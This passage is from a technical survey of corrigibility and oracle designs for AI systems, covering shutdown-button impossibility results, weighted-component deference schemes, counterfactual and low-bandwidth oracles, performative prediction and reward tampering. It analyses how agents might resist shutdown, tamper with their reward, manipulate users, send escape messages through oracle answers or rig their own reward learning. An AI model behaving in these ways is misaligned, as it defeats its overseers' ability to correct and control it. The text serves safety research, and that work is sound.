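They contrast these properties with shutdown alignment, which requires only that the agent shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down at the right times, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user came to care simply about being obeyed, this chatbot would be worse than having no chatbot.

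The robot in the off-switch game aims at shutdown alignment, since it wants to stop when stopping is better. Carey and Everitt show how uncertainty can turn this aim into obedience. If the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and can never rule out that a request is right, then it can be shutdown aligned only by obeying actual requests and keeping the human vigilant. The result guarantees only weak obedience, which doesn't cover requests that a vigilant human would never make.

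These definitions are easier to use as tests than as objectives. Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that could maximise it directly. The definition also permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as letting it continue was better for them overall.

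### Nayebi's impossibility result

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, begins with a proof that no single reward stream can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button in every environment of a certain class. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards and may not see the full state of the world. Each environment has three special features:

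- Shutting down leads to a reward of 0 forever.
- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

In the proof, the agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It also tampers with its reward as soon as it can. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 without tampering and more than 20 by tampering. Finally, an environment can contain a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and the agent will then accept the catastrophe to get the reward.

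The theorem depends mostly on these assumptions. Whatever reward the designer chooses, the class contains an environment where tampering yields more reward. In the proof, the new reward applies from the moment of tampering, so a penalty on the act itself doesn't help. The result also requires an agent that values whatever reward it will receive. Holtman's AI judges the future by its present reward function, so higher reward after tampering would not attract it. A policy-level objective would fail in the same way if the agent received it through a channel it could overwrite. The theorem is therefore better evidence about reward tampering than about the choice between histories and policies.

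### Five ranked components

Nayebi's alternative scores the assistant on five components. It uses Garber and colleagues' game, except that the assistant can also send the human a message.

| Rank | Component | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | minus the change in the probability that the off-switch works |
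| 3 | Truthfulness | 1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation |
| 5 | Task | the ordinary task utility, between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain lower down can make up for acting without approval, lying or causing avoidable side effects:

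- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the smallest impact penalty above 0.

If B = 1 and c = 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy these conditions. An agent that waits but does as badly as possible on everything else scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without approval but does as well as possible on everything else scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is always better. If c is only 0.01, α₄ has to be more than 200 times α₅.

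Here the agent defers because the first component rewards waiting, so its deference doesn't fade as it learns and doesn't depend on a correct prior. It also defers when the human is irrational, although this means it would have to ask the toddler too. In the file-deletion example, the agent always asks, which is worth 1 on average if it says nothing else. The average rises to 2 if it also tells the user which code it has and the user takes this into account.

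The first component needs only a record of whether the agent waited. The second and fourth compare the agent's move with doing nothing, so they need a model of what would otherwise have happened. Nayebi first assumed that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which allows the rest of the world to keep changing while the agent does nothing. It also suggests an auxiliary goal that penalises any increase or decrease the agent causes in the probability of a press. Like the earlier penalty for changing the agent's chance of staying on, this discourages honest reports as well as manipulation.

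The workshop version's explanation that the weight gaps avoid the impossibility result is incomplete, because a weighted sum is still a single number at each step. An action that replaced this number with a value more than twice its maximum would still be the agent's best choice. The design avoids tampering only if designers can, as Nayebi proposes, hard-code the components so that the agent cannot overwrite them.

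### How far the guarantees reach

For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimises its impact and then does the task as well as it can. This doesn't guarantee good results, because if the human approves everything, the agent will ask and then carry out a harmful action. If Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution are added, the outcome for the human is at least neutral on average.

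A second theorem allows for imperfect training. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes avoidable impact is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε_ctrl is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable score, ε_model is the error in the learned score, and the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions. With the weights above, the Δs are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 0.05 × 7/3, or about 12%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the learned score to be within ε_model of the true one for *every* history. That is much harder to achieve, because a learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in unusual situations.

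The guarantee for many rounds is weaker. It requires each Δ to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Nayebi states in the proof that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best, and otherwise relies on limiting the size of rewards. But M includes all the higher weights, so raising them to widen the gaps also raises the threshold. Solving the inequalities together gives a limit of 1/11 on γ, even when the task reward is negligible. An agent with such a low discount factor gives almost no weight to anything beyond its next step. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.09, it is more than 16,000 times as large for five rounds as for one.

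The many-round guarantee of net benefit covers almost no cases, because it requires the expected task utility in every safe situation to be at least B, the most the task can give. Even when the agent reaches this maximum every time, the formula allows no error.

Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has modified. No program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the requirements, because such a program could also solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program ever stops. A tester can, however, run the agent repeatedly for a limited number of steps and count violations. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps, but the proposed test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25%, so an agent that violates the requirements in one run out of ten would usually pass.

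## Counterfactual oracles: rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Unlike the agents in the earlier proposals, which carry out tasks, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It still affects the world, because people act on its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy, which makes investors lose confidence and so causes the bankruptcy.

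### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose an oracle has to state the probability o that a bank will fail this week. F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the oracle's score is

S(F, o) = 1 − (F − o)².

This is a proper scoring rule, which means the average score is highest when o is the true probability, provided the forecast does not affect F.

If nobody reads a forecast, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. A published forecast of 50% or less leaves that chance unchanged, but a higher one makes depositors withdraw their money and raises the chance to 95%.

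| Forecast | Chance of failure if people read it | Average score if people read it | Average score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.84 | **0.84** |
| 95% | 95% | **0.95** | 0.28 |

Either forecast is accurate once published. If the designer scores published forecasts, the oracle does best by announcing 95% and ruining the bank, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A different proper scoring rule would not remove the problem. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme.

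### Erasing answers at random

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the more pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, after which it could get the maximum reward. An oracle with an ordinary reward would give that answer.

Their main proposal is the counterfactual oracle. Once the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability ε, the system erases it. Nobody reads it, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and then scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

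R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if it did not. The expected reward for answer o is therefore

E[R | o] = ε × E[S(F, o) | erased] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second term covers the answers that people read. Such an answer earns 0 whatever it leads them to do, even if it persuades them to release the oracle. In the first term, o affects the score but not F, because nobody has seen o. The best answer is then E[F | erased], the average outcome when nobody reads the forecast. With ε = 1%, a forecast of 20% for the bank earns 0.0084 on average and a forecast of 95% earns 0.0028.

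The oracle must not be able to predict the draw. If it knew that people were going to read an answer, every answer would earn 0 and it would have no reason to be truthful. The automatic process also needs a real outcome to score the answer against. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

One test of the design used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on published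 forecasts stayed above zero because publication raised a company's profit to 30% above what the network had learned to predict.

### Real data for a hypothetical question

The oracle's reward is history-based because it is determined by the answer, whether the system erased it and what happened to the bank, all of which a history records. But the answer affects the expected reward only through the runs in which nobody read it. When someone does read the forecast, it describes a policy-conditional outcome, namely what would have happened if the system had erased it.

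This works because the erasures are random. A random erasure is not evidence of anything else, so the average outcome given an erasure equals the average outcome under the intervention do(erase). Soares and colleagues' correction term also conditioned on an event, the button not being pressed, but their agent could turn that event into evidence of a favorable coin toss. If staff erased answers only on quiet days, instead of at random, the oracle would learn how often banks fail on quiet days.

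The causal stop button needed a simulated world in which nobody wants to press the button. With a counterfactual oracle, the designer creates the required condition in reality and collects data from it. This resembles occasionally starting the can-collecting robot with a low battery. But unlike the robot, which can observe its battery level, the oracle can't observe the random draw that decides whether anyone will read its answer, so it has to give one answer for both cases. Only the rare case, in which nobody reads the answer, affects which answer is best.

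*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. People can then read every answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world where the answer is erased.

### Limiting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to talk anyone into releasing an AI. People read every answer and score it afterwards. For example, the oracle might name the company on a list of n whose shares will do best next week, and earn

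(n − r)/(n − 1),

where r is that company's eventual rank. With 11 companies, naming the one that comes third earns 0.8.

This is an ordinary history-based reward, and the protection comes from the short list. The list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If asked whether the bank will fail, the oracle would be right 80% of the time if it said "no" and 95% of the time if it said "yes", because "yes" would cause a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent.

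An advantage of the design over erasure is that people can follow the advice before judging it. To find out which research project deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgment can be entirely subjective. A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but only to questions that an automatic process can score.

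Splitting a long answer between several low-bandwidth oracles can defeat the restriction. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to choose among 1,024 options. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles, but if nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, the two halves could form a dangerous message.

### Versions without a utility function

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) argues that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure just means that the designer has selected the current question for training. The oracle learns by comparing its answer with the actual outcome, which serves as a label that the oracle had no part in producing. It keeps learning throughout its use, so it can adapt when the world changes.

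Ordinary supervised learning fixes the training set in advance, and the questions people ask later may differ from it. A counterfactual oracle's training questions are selected after it has answered. Dai takes this point from Paul Christiano's work on an approach that Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* calls counterfactual oversight. In this approach, people label a random subset of the data a system has already processed. If the system can't predict the selection, the training questions are a fair sample of all the questions it gets, and it can't behave well only in training. The outcomes may still differ between training and other questions, because they depend on whether anyone reads the answer.

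Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, goes further and removes the reward altogether. The oracle becomes a sequence predictor, a program that estimates the next observation from the earlier ones. After an erasure, a special symbol e enters the record. To answer a question, the program predicts the next observation as though e had just appeared. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions p and p′,

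P(next observation | history, e, p) = P(next observation | history, e, p′).

Without the symbol e, the program would have to find a prediction that stays true after publication. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, it would have to solve p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. The program can also estimate how much publishing a forecast changes the profit by comparing its predictions with and without e. Publishing a forecast of 6 would raise this company's profit by 1.8.

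### Goals that reach beyond one question

The expected-reward formula covers a single question. An oracle that also optimized for reward on later questions could write a persuasive message every time until somebody read one. With ε = 1%, an honest oracle in the bank example earns about 0.84 over 100 questions. If escaping would bring a reward of 1 per question, the oracle could earn up to 100 over the same questions.

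A commenter made this objection on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the design. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, meaning the oracle values only the reward for the current question. He added that the designer can define and train it that way.

Commenters on Dai's post debated whether training would produce such an oracle. Ofer described an algorithm that randomises all of a model's parameters after every failure and keeps them after every success. Each step depends on only one question, but the models that survive longest are those that also succeed on all later questions, by whatever means. Christiano answered that most commonly used algorithms roughly optimise the reward within each episode. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each error, but still thought evolutionary methods might have the problem.

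Evan Hubinger suggested that training might produce far-sighted systems anyway, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary. Dai expected gradient descent to keep shortening the system's horizon, because looking ahead makes it do worse on the current question. Hubinger was not persuaded, and the thread contains no experiment that could settle the disagreement.

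TurnTrout objected that even a short-sighted oracle might interfere with its own scoring, because the label comes from a physical process in the same world. Dai at first thought that a simple, isolated calculation of the error would prevent this. Dai later concluded that the oracle would have to minimise its error while ignoring any influence it had over the label, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Such an oracle resembles tailcalled's agent, which has to act as though its conduct never affects what people want.

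Dai also thinks it is misleading to call the design safe. For example, the oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will one day control its training signal, and it might then start giving the answers that this controller would reward.

### Other oracles, and asking again

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't erase another's. Suppose two investment firms each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profit of the same company, which would earn 6 if neither firm published a forecast. When the first firm's system erases an answer, the second firm has usually published its own. If the second forecast is 6, the profit is 7.8, and the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. The second oracle then learns from outcomes influenced by this higher forecast, and predicts about 8.9. If the firms draw their erasures separately, with ε = 1%, both forecasts settle at about 10.4, almost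 the same as the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though neither oracle was rewarded for an answer that people read. If the firms shared one random draw, so that both answers were erased together, both oracles would predict 6.

A single user can create the same problem by asking a second oracle whenever the system erases the first answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating the question. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could instead assume that the system will erase all its future answers. Armstrong answered that for n questions this has probability εⁿ, or one in a million for three questions with ε = 1%. The oracle would then describe a world in which its user repeatedly gets no answer and probably becomes frustrated. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer.

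Another commenter worried about oracles that do not reason causally. Such an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles have already done. It could reason that if it writes an escape message, others probably did too, and that one that got free might release it in the moments before it shuts down. The zero reward for published answers doesn't remove this incentive to write escape messages, and Hudson's reward for accepting updates also relied on causal reasoning.

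### Very rare erasures

Users never see erased answers, which is a reason to keep ε small, but the oracle learns only from those answers. With ε = 1%, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Early in training, the oracle's answers are also close to random and people read 99% of them, so the design gives little protection against an answer that happens to be harmful.

Designers can reduce both problems by training the oracle on past events before anyone reads its answers, and using erasures only to keep it up to date. They should also leave published answers out of training instead of recording them as zeros, since a zero doesn't show whether the answer was right. Neither step helps with questions about unprecedented situations, where designers may have to wait a long time for a relevant erasure.

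### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

A counterfactual answer is sometimes more useful than a self-consistent one. People who ask about a danger usually hope to prevent it, and if a warning helps them do so, its prediction turns out to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to avoid it. A doctor can use a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the warning to see what to prevent.

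A counterfactual oracle's answer is less useful to someone who has to plan around the answer's effects. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that it describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads the answer, because anyone who asks the question intends to read it. For example, an investor who reads a profit forecast of 6 and relies on it will be wrong by 1.8.

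Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. One simple method is to publish a forecast, observe the result and retrain. For the company, this gives 6, then 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5, approaching 10.5. The forecast this method converges to is accurate but not necessarily harmless, since a forecast that the bank has a 95% chance of failing is also accurate once published.

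Heitzig's own concern is with questions that have several self-consistent answers. In one example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would each make that number come true. An oracle that picks one is deciding the founder's future on grounds that the question did not supply. Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities instead. If f(C) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C, the answer is the smallest C for which

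C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

If a reader narrows the set to any part of it and acts on that part, the resulting probability is still in the set, and every value in the set can result this way. The empty set counts as a part and represents refusing to answer, so the oracle's set always includes the probability the event would have without a forecast. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has no choice to make.

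If the answer must be an interval, and announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than announcing the values in it, the interval often runs from the outcome without a forecast to the outcome that repeated publishing and retraining would reach. For the company, this is 6 to 10.5. If the start-up has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, the interval is 10% to 40%, which leaves out the two optimistic answers. Heitzig's variant includes every self-consistent answer, but for the start-up it runs from 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information.

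### Competing forecasters

A reader can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take in response. Because each forecast assumes a particular action, it can't change the outcome of that action by influencing what the reader does. But the forecaster can still influence which action the reader picks, and only the forecast for that action gets a score.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Action 1 leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and action 2 leads to one 25% of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the reader takes action 1 and the average score is about −0.69. If it claims that action 1 succeeds only 20% of the time, the reader takes action 2, so nobody tests the false claim. The average score then rises to −0.56 because the result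 of action 2 is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises a reader who always takes the action with the best forecast.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. With two, forecaster 1's score is

s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q),

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken, q is the true distribution of outcomes and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. If the reader takes a more predictable action, both terms rise, so neither forecaster gains from steering the reader. The reader uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. Suppose both forecasters make the false claim about action 1, so that each scores 0. If one of them switches to the truth, the reader takes action 1, and the honest forecaster scores −0.69 − (−0.92) ≈ 0.22.

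Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, the reader takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither forecaster could gain by changing its answers. Both forecasters are also honest about that action. The score is history-based because it depends only on the forecasts, the action taken and the outcome, and the reader never has to discard an answer.

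The forecasters still have little reason to be accurate about actions the reader rejects. To get reliable forecasts for those actions, the reader must sometimes choose at random, for the same reason that the counterfactual oracle needs erasures. Hudson shows that the random choice can exclude actions too dangerous to try.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models with an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions they steered the user towards but less accurate overall. Models that competed became more accurate about all eight actions, and their users did better. The theorems assume that the forecasters have the same information, which Hudson regards as the main gap in the theory. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to cover the choices a forecast could influence.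 If a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still predict a disappointing meal, which leads the diner to order something cheap.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and others at the nonprofit LawZero are trying to build a predictor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the plan as Scientist AI and acknowledged that it resembles earlier oracles. The system estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The data records most text as something that someone said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat is therefore evidence about its author, and the system has no reason to imitate it.

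*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. It requires training to be consequence-invariant, which means that nothing in training may favour a predictor because of what its published predictions cause. The designers may not choose between two versions by checking which one did better after release. A counterfactual oracle learns from real outcomes that have been shielded from its answers, whereas the Scientist AI does not learn from the outcomes of its own predictions until the designers train a new version on a larger dataset.

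It can still take the effects of publication into account. If Q(y | x) is the predicted probability of y given x, the system should publish a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

If several values satisfy this, a separate program chooses among them using a rule people can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful one. The table compares the methods on the two earlier examples.

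| Method | Bank failure | Company profit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring published forecasts | 95% | 10.5 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 6 |
| Heitzig's smallest set or interval | 20% | 6 to 10.5 |
| Scientist AI, preferring less harm | 20% | 10.5 |

The Scientist AI gives the most useful answer in both cases, but it has to predict the effects of unpublished forecasts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals as an open problem. The counterfactual oracle gives a less useful profit forecast, but every erasure tests it directly.

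Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, but Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training never rewards such plans. The bound follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on those two expectations.

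The guarantee also covers only one predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave systems of several interacting predictors to future work. Such systems matter because the two investment firms' oracles were each safe alone but together produced a self-fulfilling forecast. The bound does not apply to an agent built around the predictor either. Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, reports that critics also worry that the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper and that it may arrive too late to matter.

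## What policy-level rewards cost in practice

### Estimating what did not happen

Bengio and colleagues' predictor has to estimate the effects of unpublished forecasts, and most of the earlier proposals similarly require information about hypothetical cases. Training produces only actual histories, so designers must get this information elsewhere. Counterfactual oracles use random erasures, tailcalled's stop button uses a causal model, and Hudson's reward uses a learned predictor.

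| Source | Assumption | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The agent cannot predict the draw | The agent behaves well only when it expects a score |
| Causal model | The equations also hold in conditions nobody has observed | The agent chooses policies that work only in the model |
| Learned predictor | Training included enough cases of the rare condition | The forecasts are wrong exactly where the score depends on them |

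An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated score tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten policies each have a true score of 8, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is then 9 unless all ten are too low, which happens about once in 1,000 cases. If one of the ten were instead a harmful policy with a true score of 2 and an estimate of 9.5, the agent would choose it.

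With an ordinary reward, the agent can correct this kind of error through experience. It follows the policy, receives 2, and lowers its estimate. But if the score depends on what the agent would do after a button press, and nobody presses the button, following the policy provides no evidence about the error.

### Tampering with the reward

History-based rewards also have a measurement problem, because the program that calculates the reward and the sensors that supply its data are part of the agent's environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with either one.

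In their gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area for a user who wants only diamonds. The reward at each step is

θ_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_R × (rocks in the goal area),

where θ_D and θ_R are each 1 or −1. The initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. Passing the user corrects both settings, but the agent can also flip either one by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it gets 2 per step for a result that is worth 0 to the user.

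One remedy is to have the agent judge the future by its present reward function, as Holtman's AI does. The result then depends on whether the agent takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour. If it does, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its present reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds. This second agent chooses its actions by what would happen if it never changed its goal, which is a policy-conditional outcome.

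In another version, the agent sees only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can prevent this whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The designer rewards the agent only while it follows that policy, which here means taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. This is Shah's construction again, and a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. No history-based reward can prevent the agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function cannot penalise anything after the replacement.

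### Rigging what the agent learns

Some agents learn their reward function from people while already acting on it, which gives them a reason to influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, and the child adopts whichever goal the parent names. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the goal by deciding which parent to ask.

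A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change which reward function it should expect to learn. Rigging can make the agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 while asking the father yields 1, even though asking her is worse under the reward function for either career.

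The rigging agent maximises a history-based reward. Each complete history determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and averaging the functions, weighted by these probabilities, gives that history a single score.

Under the proposed counterfactual remedy, the designer picks a default policy and has the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own function and put it inside. It gains nothing by doing this if it is instead told to maximise the function that people would have put there if they had never switched the agent on.

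One test of this used a gridworld where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is closer, but the default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer determines the correct goal.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, by its own estimate | Ordinary learner, by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
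| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say, but the ordinary learner has to walk over and hear her answer before it counts. In the second, it avoids asking anyone. Without asking, it gives each career a weight of one half, so taking the banker's money seems worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and follows the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree.

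The experiment gave the agents the correct probabilities for the parents' answers. An agent that was wrongly certain that the mother would say "banker" would take the money without asking and never discover the mistake. Everitt and colleagues state the general assumption that people set the reward the same way in the actual world and in the imagined one.

Even an accurate counterfactual can lead the agent to ignore a correction. If people object to damage the agent has done, but the default policy would have caused none, they would not have objected under that policy, so the agent has no reason to adopt their correction. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process itself,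 so that people can turn it off if it causes trouble.

### Plans that the agent wants to drop

A score that is not linear in probabilities can favour a plan the agent wants to abandon halfway. The economist Peter Diamond gave an example in 1967. A government has one indivisible good, and two people, A and B, have equal claims to it. Giving it to A is as good as giving it to B, but many people think tossing a coin is better than either because it gives both a fair chance. The independence axiom rules out this preference, and so does every history-based reward that records only who gets the good.

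Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replace independence with weaker axioms and a preference for such tosses. They prove that the score must then be a quadratic function of the two people's expected utilities. One function of this kind is

W = a + b + ab,

where a and b are the chances that A and B get the good. Giving it to A outright scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

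If the coin lands in A's favour and the agent recalculates from that point, handing over the good scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.25. The same is true after every later toss, so the agent never hands over the good.

Machina (1989) replied to this kind of objection in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, arguing that past risks still count. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote the central idea that a risk someone has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", not irrelevant. On this view, B has already consumed a half chance of getting the good.

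The same formula supports this reply if the agent applies it to the whole plan. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that a second toss if the first person wins would give the other person an overall chance of 3/4 and the first person 1/4. That plan scores 1 + 3/16 ≈ 1.19, less than the 1.25 for keeping to the first result.

Bradley and Stefánsson also describe a harder case with a third person, C, and a coin toss between A and B that uses up a small part of the good, say 1%. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to C avoids the loss, so an agent that looks only ahead drops the plan. An agent that foresees dropping the plan won't toss the coin. Only an agent that keeps to its plan can give A and B a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that keeping to the plan is rational, because dropping it would destroy the benefit of the chances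 the agent had already given.

An agent rewarded for what its policy would lead to has to remember how it reached its current state, and this makes the problem harder to solve. Standard methods such as Q-learning work backwards, finding the best continuation from each later state and ignoring what might have happened instead. Gul and Lantto prove, for continuous preferences over lotteries with money prizes, that people can solve problems by working backwards only if they have no preference for mixing two equally good lotteries. They suspect that examples about fairness matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Thornley's sum over history lengths is also not linear in probabilities, which is why its agent may give something up to commit itself before a coin toss.

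### Environments that respond to the policy

People also react to what they know about an agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car is tested by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and the careful days look better. But once drivers learn that all cars of this type are careful, they may cut in front of them. The careful policy then does worse than the test suggested.

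The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the puzzle as a conflict between dominance, which favours taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed, and maximising expected utility, which favours taking only the closed one.

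Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers and a predictor that knows the agent's policy, including any randomness in it. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, doing so earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is therefore always better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is always to take one box, although on every occasion the other action would earn more.

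A learner that estimates the value of each action will not find this policy if it keeps exploring. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a policy where every action is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. A learner that stopped exploring early might stay with one box, but only because it hadn't found out that taking both earns more given its current policy.

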